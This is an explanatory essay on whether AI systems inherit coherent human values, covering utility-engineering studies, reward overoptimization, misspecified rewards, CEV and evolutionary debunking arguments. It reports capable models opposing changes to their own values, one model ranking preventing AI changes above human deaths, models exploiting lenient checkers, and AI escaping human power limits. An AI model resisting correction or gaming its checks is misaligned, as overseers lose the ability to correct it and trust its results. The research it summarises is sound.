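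A model could describe human preferences well and still have none that hang together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by making 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders. They then found the average utility μ and the spread σ for each outcome that best reproduced the choices, using

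P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time.

More capable models chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Their preferences were also circular less often. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in under 1% of the trios that Mazeika and colleagues sampled. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

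The more capable models' utilities also resembled each other more. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the reason, and this resemblance would be expected if larger models learn the same human writing more thoroughly. GPT-4o's preference for early money followed the same hyperbolic curve as people's, though the main analysis excluded models whose answers formed no consistent curve. To look for something like Hamilton's rule, the researchers scored outcomes by multiplying how far an AI would spread by how similar the new AIs would be to it. For some models, the correlation between utilities and this score was above 0.5. More capable models were more opposed to power gained by force, but also to having their own values changed.

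The most widely discussed finding was that GPT-4o would apparently trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with a neutral answer added, and GPT-4o chose that answer every time. GPT-4o may still have a preference. A manager who claims to have no favourite among job applicants may reveal one when forced to choose, and random choices would not have produced a consistent ranking of countries. But a preference that appears only when the model has no neutral answer available is poor evidence of what it would do in an emergency.

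Choosing consistently from a fixed list is also a fairly easy test. Someone who prefers a quiet flat to a higher salary should still prefer it if the flat becomes quieter. For *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between these and 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one. Models passed between 10% and 80% of comparisons. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41%, the smaller Mini version 54% and the still smaller Nano 25%, so consistency didn't simply rise with size. Extended reasoning raised all three scores by 17 to 33 percentage points.

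The base model GLM-4.5 had the lowest score, 10%, while its post-trained version scored 71–80%. This gap does not show that post-training creates coherent values, because the test favours decisive models. A model that always picks the same side passes because its choices never dip, but a single dip fails a model whose choices mostly move in the right direction. The base model showed a clear upward trend in 87% of comparisons, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, barely responded to how attractive the versions were.

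Models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, and most consistent about saving lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing disagreements in human writing. If so, a larger model would represent those disagreements more accurately without resolving them.

Preferences also depend on what the model is writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no stated purpose. The models' rankings of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another were much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across contexts was about 2.5 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude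 Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues suspect that this variation comes from pretraining, because models from three countries all showed it. That fits the view that a model is a mixture of authors, though they didn't test any base models. The most context-dependent model was also probably the most capable, so more capable models may be better at telling which kind of person is speaking, as well as having a steadier overall ranking.

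Even a stable preference ranking may not motivate a model. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) found rankings in seven recent models that predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. Adding a plea for effort produced the better work 77% of the time, so the models could have tried harder. The models also did worse work for harmful causes, so some outcomes do affect their behaviour. Perhaps the differences between the outcomes in the main test were too small to matter, or perhaps the models had learned to answer questions about their preferences without caring about the answers.

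Larger models clearly know what people like. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The model could do this without understanding individuals. If 70% of people prefer one life in a pair, a model that always picks the majority's favourite will match a random person's choice 70% of the time, while two random people will agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

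### Training too hard towards a reward

A developer can also keep the model the same size and train it harder. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this stops helping. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of the raters and treated its scores as the true reward. Its choices trained smaller reward models, whose scores then trained a language model. The true reward rose at first and later fell, following the curve

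true reward = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. The starting model's reward is set at zero. A larger α means faster gains, and a larger β means that the smaller reward model's errors spoil them sooner. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the RLHF formula.)

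The reward peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.4, chosen only to illustrate the curve's shape.

| *d* | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.2 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 | −1.7 |

The smaller reward model's scores keep rising after the true reward has begun to fall, so a developer who watches only those scores will miss the decline. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons helped. Increasing the size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. The true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the original model with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion.

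In ordinary training, the "true" reward on this curve would be whatever raters prefer, including flattery, so its fall shows only the damage from copying those preferences inaccurately.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the best achievable gain grows with √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Its experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit this well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons. The experiments covered choosing the best of many answers and an idealised version of reinforcement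 learning, so the full training process might behave differently.

### Values that the reward leaves out

A reward that measures one thing perfectly can still do harm if it omits another. Suppose someone has ten hours to split between entertainment and sleep, and values *a* hours of entertainment and *b* hours of sleep at ln *a* + ln *b*. A recommendation system earns reward only for *a*.

| Entertainment (*a*) | 1 | 5 | 9 | 9.9 | 9.99 |
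|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep (*b*) | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Value to the person | 2.20 | 3.22 | 2.20 | −0.01 | −2.30 |

The system's reward rises at every step. The person also benefits until *a* reaches 5, so the system would look successful in early tests, but by the last column the person sleeps for 36 seconds.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this kind of loss is unavoidable under certain conditions. The things people value must compete for something limited, and the reward must leave out at least one of them. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The neglected thing must also be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. If something guaranteed the person two hours of sleep, the worst result would be ln 8 + ln 2 = 2.77, which is better than the starting point. There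 would also be no loss if the value were *a* + *b*, because an hour of entertainment would then fully make up for an hour of sleep.

Evolved preferences fit these conditions fairly well. People need food, rest, safety and company, and having plenty of one seldom makes up for having none of another. A reward is most likely to leave out things that people value but rarely write down or rate, such as being able to shift in a chair or keep an ordinary habit.

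The theorem describes the limit, and a particular flawed reward may do little damage before then. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any degree of error, however small, allows some reward that would be catastrophic to pursue. But the reward in the proof is artificial, and according to the paper, most natural rewards will probably be well aligned if they must match human values closely.

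One remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything the reward leaves out. In the example, this would keep sleep at nine hours and leave no time for more entertainment, so it would be safe but useless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who keeps updating the reward. At the start, another hour of entertainment is worth much more than an hour of sleep, so the person rewards entertainment and stops when the two are worth the same. If the system moves one hour at a time, it overshoots to six hours of entertainment at worst, which does almost no harm. If it can move five hours before the person looks again, it can do nearly all the damage in the table. Updating the reward therefore works only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't interfere with their attempts to correct it.

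### Rewards from a program

Much of the reward in current training comes from programs instead of people. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, puts training on these program-based rewards last, after training on human preferences. When a program checks only the result, a solution that no person would write or enjoy reading can earn full reward. Honesty or kindness will persist through this training if it helps the model succeed, if nothing discourages it, or if developers also reward it directly.

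In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), models were supposed to put their final answers in a box, but the checking program also accepted unboxed answers. In some long or fast training runs, the models stopped using the box. With an added reward for length, two of three runs of one model ended with under 17% of answers correct by a strict checker that required the box, although the lenient checker still gave high scores. When the researchers retrained the drifting set-ups with the strict checker, none drifted. Boxing an answer is only a formatting habit, so this is weak evidence about values, but it shows that a habit can, though won't always, disappear when nothing rewards it, and that rewarding it directly can preserve it.

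This training may change models less than it seems to. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) describes the view that it mostly sharpens what the base model could already do, making rare successes common. If so, human writing still determines which behaviours training can select from. That writing includes examples of cheating as well as honest work, and if cheating passes the tests, sharpening will make the model cheat more often.

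Evidence on whether earlier values survive is mostly indirect. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced models' values through post-training and found that they formed largely when models learned to imitate example answers. Later training on ordinary human comparisons changed these values little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. Training on comparisons between answers with sharply different values could override the earlier ones. The paper cites a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern for safety more broadly.

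Correct and incorrect solutions to an algebra problem also express much the same values, so training on algebra may leave a model's values mostly intact. Tasks that reward dishonesty would be more dangerous. This prediction is an inference from a different kind of training, and many small changes could add up over very long training. Tice and colleagues' study of stories about well-behaved AIs didn't cover tasks checked by a program either.

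### Power without the human limits

A preference can become more dangerous even if training doesn't change it. People have always had ambition, greed and a wish for revenge, but any one person's power to act on them was limited.

One limit on a person's power is that people are roughly equal in strength. The strongest man in a village has to sleep, and three of his neighbours can overpower him. If a drive for dominance evolved under those conditions, there was little selection pressure for a feeling of having enough power.

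People also depend on one another. A dictator needs soldiers, tax collectors and cooks, and has to keep most of them willing to obey. Neighbours who exchange favours have a selfish reason to help only while future favours are worth enough to them. Suppose an AI can do almost everything for itself, so that a person's favour saves it only half the effort that returning the favour takes. It then has no selfish reason to help, even if they are certain to meet again. The AI would need some other reason, such as caring about the person.

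Death also limits how long a person's goals have influence. A ruler's successors often abandon the ruler's plans, and children grow up to question what their parents wanted. But developers can store a model's parameters and run exactly the same model decades later.

Training on human writing doesn't give a model any of these limits, because they are facts about human bodies and circumstances, not preferences. A model can learn from biographies that kings feared assassination without becoming vulnerable to it. It can also learn how people behave when they depend on their neighbours, though it may not have that dependence itself.

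Differences between people also limit the harm their preferences do. If one manager favours job applicants who write in a certain style, applicants can try another firm, whose manager may prefer a different one. But if thousands of firms use the same model, applicants face the same preference at all of them. Similarly, GPT-4's preference for AI-written product descriptions would matter little in one shop but could shut human writers out of a whole market.

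Today's AI systems are limited by their need for electricity, chips and people to maintain them, and companies usually replace a model within a few years. Several companies have systems of similar strength, which might keep each other in check. Human writing also contains many condemnations of tyrants, and the more capable models in Mazeika and colleagues' study gave unfavourable answers about power gained by force. But the models gave up nothing by answering a questionnaire this way, and most of the people who wrote those condemnations never had the chance to become tyrants.

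The limits on AI systems are also easier to remove than the limits on people. A company can't stop its director from needing sleep or growing old, but it can let an AI run without supervision, control its own servers or copy itself. Each of these decisions could save money, but would make it harder for someone to change the AI's objective later.

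## Whether evolved values should be the target

If an AI's objective may be hard to change later, developers need to choose it well at the start. Suppose a developer could choose which evolved preferences an AI inherits. Most people would keep sympathy and remove the urge to dominate. They would disagree more about the wish to see wrongdoers suffer, the special concern people have for their own children, and the belief that a human matters more than a pig.

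The developer could aim for whatever most people prefer, which is practical because social scientists know how to measure preferences. But Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that some people are sadists and that humanity's moral record is poor. The developer could instead aim for what is right, but people don't agree on what that is. Two proposals start from people as they are but allow that people can be wrong about what they want.

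### What people would want on reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, applies this idea to everyone. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agree.

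CEV would correct more than false beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has made up the reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

Better information often won't change an evolved preference, such as the inborn taste for storing too little food in Rayo and Robson's model. Under CEV, such a preference would change only if the person also wished to be less attached to it.

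People's extrapolated wishes may conflict, and Yudkowsky did not want to settle conflicts by a simple vote. A strong, clear preference in 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one in 60%. It should also be easier for these wishes to prevent something than to require it. Suppose the AI predicts that we ourselves, after growing far beyond what we can now imagine, would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't yet understand. It shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop us from destroying what we have. (The essay later treats these rules as provisional.)

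The method is indirect because programmers would probably get any list of moral principles wrong. A list written in 1800, for example, might have protected slavery. People also have hundreds of drives, so an AI that served ten of them perfectly could still act against the rest.

LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page notes that nobody knows how to compute CEV and that people's values may not converge. Where values don't converge, the AI is supposed to keep options open. Yudkowsky also worried that only 20% of people might turn out to be kind, in which case the other 80% could vote to exclude them. His essay doesn't rule this out in advance, because programmers who dictated the result would be imposing their own values on everyone. At most, they could appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and decide whether to switch the system off.

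### Dearnaley's evolutionary definition

Dearnaley finds CEV too loosely defined to rely on. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* instead defines human values as the evolved adaptations people have about outcomes. These include liking flowers, seashores and mild weather, and wanting all the money in every bank vault in town. They also include the compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that nearly all of that money belongs to someone else.

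The main advantage Dearnaley claims is that scientists can study these values. An AI could start learning them without first settling what is truly good or whether machines can be conscious. The theory would also explain why people have a value and when it might mislead them. But many hypotheses in evolutionary psychology remain untested, so researchers know from the definition what to look for but can't yet say in detail what those values are.

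Dearnaley also uses evolution to decide who deserves moral weight, and compares an AI to a beaver's dam, something a species builds for its own benefit. Fairness evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, which have interests of their own, so Dearnaley considers it a dangerous mistake to give an AI moral weight. A human mind copied into a computer would deserve moral weight, because its motives evolved.

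A commenter objected that human values conflict, so they can't settle what anyone should do. Dearnaley replied that the definition covers only the values that the great majority share. That limit makes the definition less useful, because developers mostly need help where people disagree. The commenter added that ambition and the urge to dominate are human too, so an AI that copied human values might be dangerous. Dearnaley agreed that an AI shouldn't copy every human value. For example, it should support every human's right to live but not claim that right for itself.

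The charge of tribalism is harder to answer. People evolved to favour their own group, and the commenter called concern for all humanity "a late and strange development". Dearnaley argues that fairness covers every member of a society, and that global trade has made the whole species one society. But trading partners still go to war with each other. Dearnaley's better argument is that small-group loyalty has become dangerous in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons. People reach that conclusion by reflection, though, and it doesn't show that they evolved to care about everyone.

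Outdated appetites raise the same difficulty. An AI might ask whether to respect people's love of sugar and fat, or the appetites they would have if evolution had adapted them to supermarkets. Dearnaley accepts that evolutionary psychology doesn't answer this. In practice, societies let people do as they like when little is at stake, but urge restraint and print warning labels as the danger grows, and most people approve because they also want to stay alive.

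Dearnaley therefore returns to something like CEV for harmful preferences that no longer fit the environment. The AI would discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point. Evolutionary psychology would supply the starting values, which reflection would then correct.

### Whether their origin discredits our values

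Both proposals assume that evolved values are a reasonable place to start. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* challenge this assumption. Dale and Saad adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which someone believes baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief may still be true (one species does grow there), but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. A debunker argues that natural selection worked like the pill, because it favoured values that helped people leave more descendants, whether or not those values were correct.

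Joyce thinks people evolved to *believe* in moral obligations because desires are unreliable. The lecture notes *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022) explain that someone who merely wants to help may be too tired or distracted to do it, but someone who believes they must help is more dependable. In *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2021) likewise describes research suggesting that the moral sense evolved chiefly to promote cooperation in small tribes.

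A belief's usefulness isn't enough to discredit it. An ancestor who saw three lions enter a thicket and two come out benefited from staying away only because one lion was still there. Joyce therefore also has to claim that moral beliefs would have been just as useful if they were false. The notes compare this to John, who is paranoid about Sally and would think she meant him harm whatever she did. Knowing this, we have no reason to trust his opinion of her, but we haven't learned that she is harmless. Joyce needs another argument to show that moral beliefs are probably false, and the notes point out that this argument would not depend on evolution.

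*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) instead argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Street points to judgements most people accept, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel they ought to kill other men's babies, and the mothers might not resent them for it.

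Realists have to explain how selection relates to independent moral truth. If there is no relation, Street says, following evolved values is like sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer, so anyone who arrived would just be lucky. The alternative claim, that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths, is a scientific hypothesis, and Street argues that a simpler one does better. The feeling that favours call for a return produces useful behaviour, as does the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and biologists can explain both without mentioning moral truth.

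Street holds that what is valuable depends on what people value, and that a judgement is mistaken if it wouldn't survive careful comparison with the person's other values. Selection gave people their starting values, but that isn't a reason to reject them. Street's argument leaves values unsupported only if they were supposed to match a truth independent of us.

Realists can reply that people correct their evolved values by reflecting on them. Street answers that reflection always tests some values against others, so if all of them are contaminated, the ones used for testing are too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that some people conclude that everyone should stop having children, which natural selection can hardly explain. This suggests that reasoning can lead people to values very different from the ones they evolved, but it doesn't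 show that the new values are closer to the truth.

Another reply is that helping others might both promote survival and be right for the same reason, which is that it prevents harm. Selection would then have led people to true moral beliefs without anyone having to detect moral truth. But this reply assumes that preventing harm is right, and a debunker can ask why we should trust that belief.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, answers that if pain is bad, selection gave people a true belief by making them dislike pain. If pain is not bad, people who believe it is are mistaken, but realists already had to worry about that possibility, regardless of evolution. Street questions whether realists can explain why pain is bad. If a drug made someone enjoy the sensation of a broken leg, it would be odd to insist that the sensation itself was still bad for them. If pain means a sensation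 that people want to stop, its badness depends on their attitude.

Other philosophers dispute the biology behind debunking arguments. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues against the main objections to the view that natural selection favored an ability to detect moral truths. *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism* (Isserow) and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* both argue that debunkers have not made their accounts of how morality evolved plausible enough. Such doubts also count against Dearnaley's use of evolutionary psychology to define human values, because it needs similar hypotheses.

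### Arguments against particular values

Some debunkers challenge only particular values. Dale and Saad list several examples. Wiegman challenges retribution, the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Punishing cheats could have helped our ancestors cooperate whether or not the cheats deserved it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolutionary explanations undermine egoism but not equal concern for everyone. Jaquet traces the preference for our own species to tribalism.

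Joshua Greene argues against moral rules that forbid some acts even when they would save more lives. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wouldn't push a man off a bridge to stop it. Greene attributes the difference to an evolved alarm at hands-on violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a test in which a lever drops the man off the bridge. If people still object to pulling the lever, alarm at hands-on violence can't be the whole explanation.

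These narrower arguments are more useful to a developer, because they leave other values to judge by. But they need a reason to reject one evolved value and keep another, since sympathy evolved just as the desire for revenge did, and probably began as sympathy for people nearby. A value with a suspicious origin may also have good reasons behind it. For example, many people think the large differences between humans and other animals justify a special status for humans, however those differences arose.

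### What the arguments could do to an AI

Dale and Saad think that even unsound debunking arguments could affect AI alignment, because they may still reasonably lower a developer's confidence. The most sweeping of these arguments would leave the developer with nothing to aim for. Telling the AI to discover the true morality and follow it wouldn't help, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement.

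More modest arguments would limit the choice of target. If developers combine people's preferences, they have to decide whose to include. A debunking argument might give them a reason to leave out preferences shaped by hostility to outsiders. It might also support including the preferences of digital minds, if people are biased against such minds only because of whom their ancestors could cooperate with.

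Dearnaley draws nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same biology. Dearnaley thinks it is a mistake to extend moral feelings to AI because they evolved for dealing with other living things, while a debunker might think we should extend them. Evolution can't settle this, because knowing how a feeling arose doesn't tell us whom it should cover. Dearnaley also argues on practical grounds that giving rights to a powerful, badly aligned AI could lead to human extinction.

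A capable AI might also change its own values after meeting these arguments. Developers could try to remove them from its training data, but the premises are scattered through science and philosophy. The AI might notice the gap and infer that someone had hidden a good reason to change its values. If developers instead trained it to accept sound debunking arguments, it might apply the lesson too widely, for example by rejecting the preference for our own species as tribal and then rejecting loyalty to friends and family too. It could also debunk the values it was trained to have, since the people who chose them are products of evolution.

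Dale and Saad report no experiments on this. In a language model, the effect would last only as long as the conversation or an agent's record, unless developers later trained on the result. Researchers could test whether such arguments change what a model does as well as what it says.

A wrong change of values could be catastrophic, but people can usually correct a missed change later. Dale and Saad therefore want AI systems to err towards changing too little. They propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree.

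In their example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian (who judges acts by total welfare), a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong whatever the results) and a defender of common-sense morality. Each reads made-up evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth. They then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without being told that the person is imaginary. One vote against is enough to stop the killing.

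If each member independently had a 10% chance of voting to kill, all three would do so only once in 1,000 votes. But copies of one model may fall for the same argument, and if they always voted together, the chance would still be 10%. Dale and Saad suggest varying the members' design and training data as well as their instructions. Even then, a parliament suits only decisions where doing nothing is safe, which excludes driving and combat.

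### One case: favouring one's own country

Suppose a government uses an AI to distribute a medicine. The supply would save 100 lives at home or 180 abroad, where the disease is more common. Most citizens want the medicine used at home.

Dearnaley's definition doesn't clearly decide the case. Loyalty to one's group and fairness within a society both evolved. If the relevant society is the whole species, the AI should send the medicine abroad, but if it is the country, the AI should keep it at home. People can form a group over something as slight as a taste in paintings, so the evolved disposition doesn't determine which group matters.

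Under CEV, the AI would also consult the foreign patients' extrapolated wishes. Each country's wish to put itself first would conflict with the others', so the AI couldn't act on all of them. Yudkowsky suggests asking what policy people would recommend if they couldn't mention their own names. They might agree to save the most lives, or that each country should look after its own people. If they agreed on neither, the AI would keep its options open, and patients would die while it waited.

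De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument, extended from self-interest to group interest, favours sending the medicine abroad, because only equal concern for everyone survives it. Joyce's argument undermines both the belief that all lives count equally and the belief that compatriots come first, so it doesn't support sending the medicine abroad. For Street, the answer depends on whether a citizen's loyalty would survive comparison with their other values, so two citizens could reach opposite conclusions without either being mistaken. A realist might say that people who depend on one another really owe each other more, and that their dependence also explains why loyalty was useful.

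A developer may find the case against loyalty only partly convincing. Suppose a compatriot's life counts twice as much as a foreigner's on the loyal view and equally on the impartial view, and a debunking argument lowers the developer's confidence in the loyal view from 90% to 60%. If the developer follows whichever view seems more likely, the medicine still goes to compatriots.

If the developer weights each view by its probability, the answer changes. Suppose a foreigner's life counts as 1 on both views. Sending the medicine is then worth 180 both before and after the argument, while the value of keeping it falls from 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 = 190 to 160. The result also depends on how the developer compares the two views. Keeping the medicine requires more than 80% confidence in the loyal view if a foreigner's life is fixed at 1, but about 89% if a compatriot's life is fixed at 1 instead.

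Dale and Saad suggest that the right target may depend on what an AI can affect. A personal assistant that affects only its user can follow that user's preferences, while an AI that acts for a government might combine the preferences of everyone with a stake in its decisions. In this case, someone would first have to decide whether the foreign patients have a stake, and the citizens' preference for their own group could easily influence that decision.
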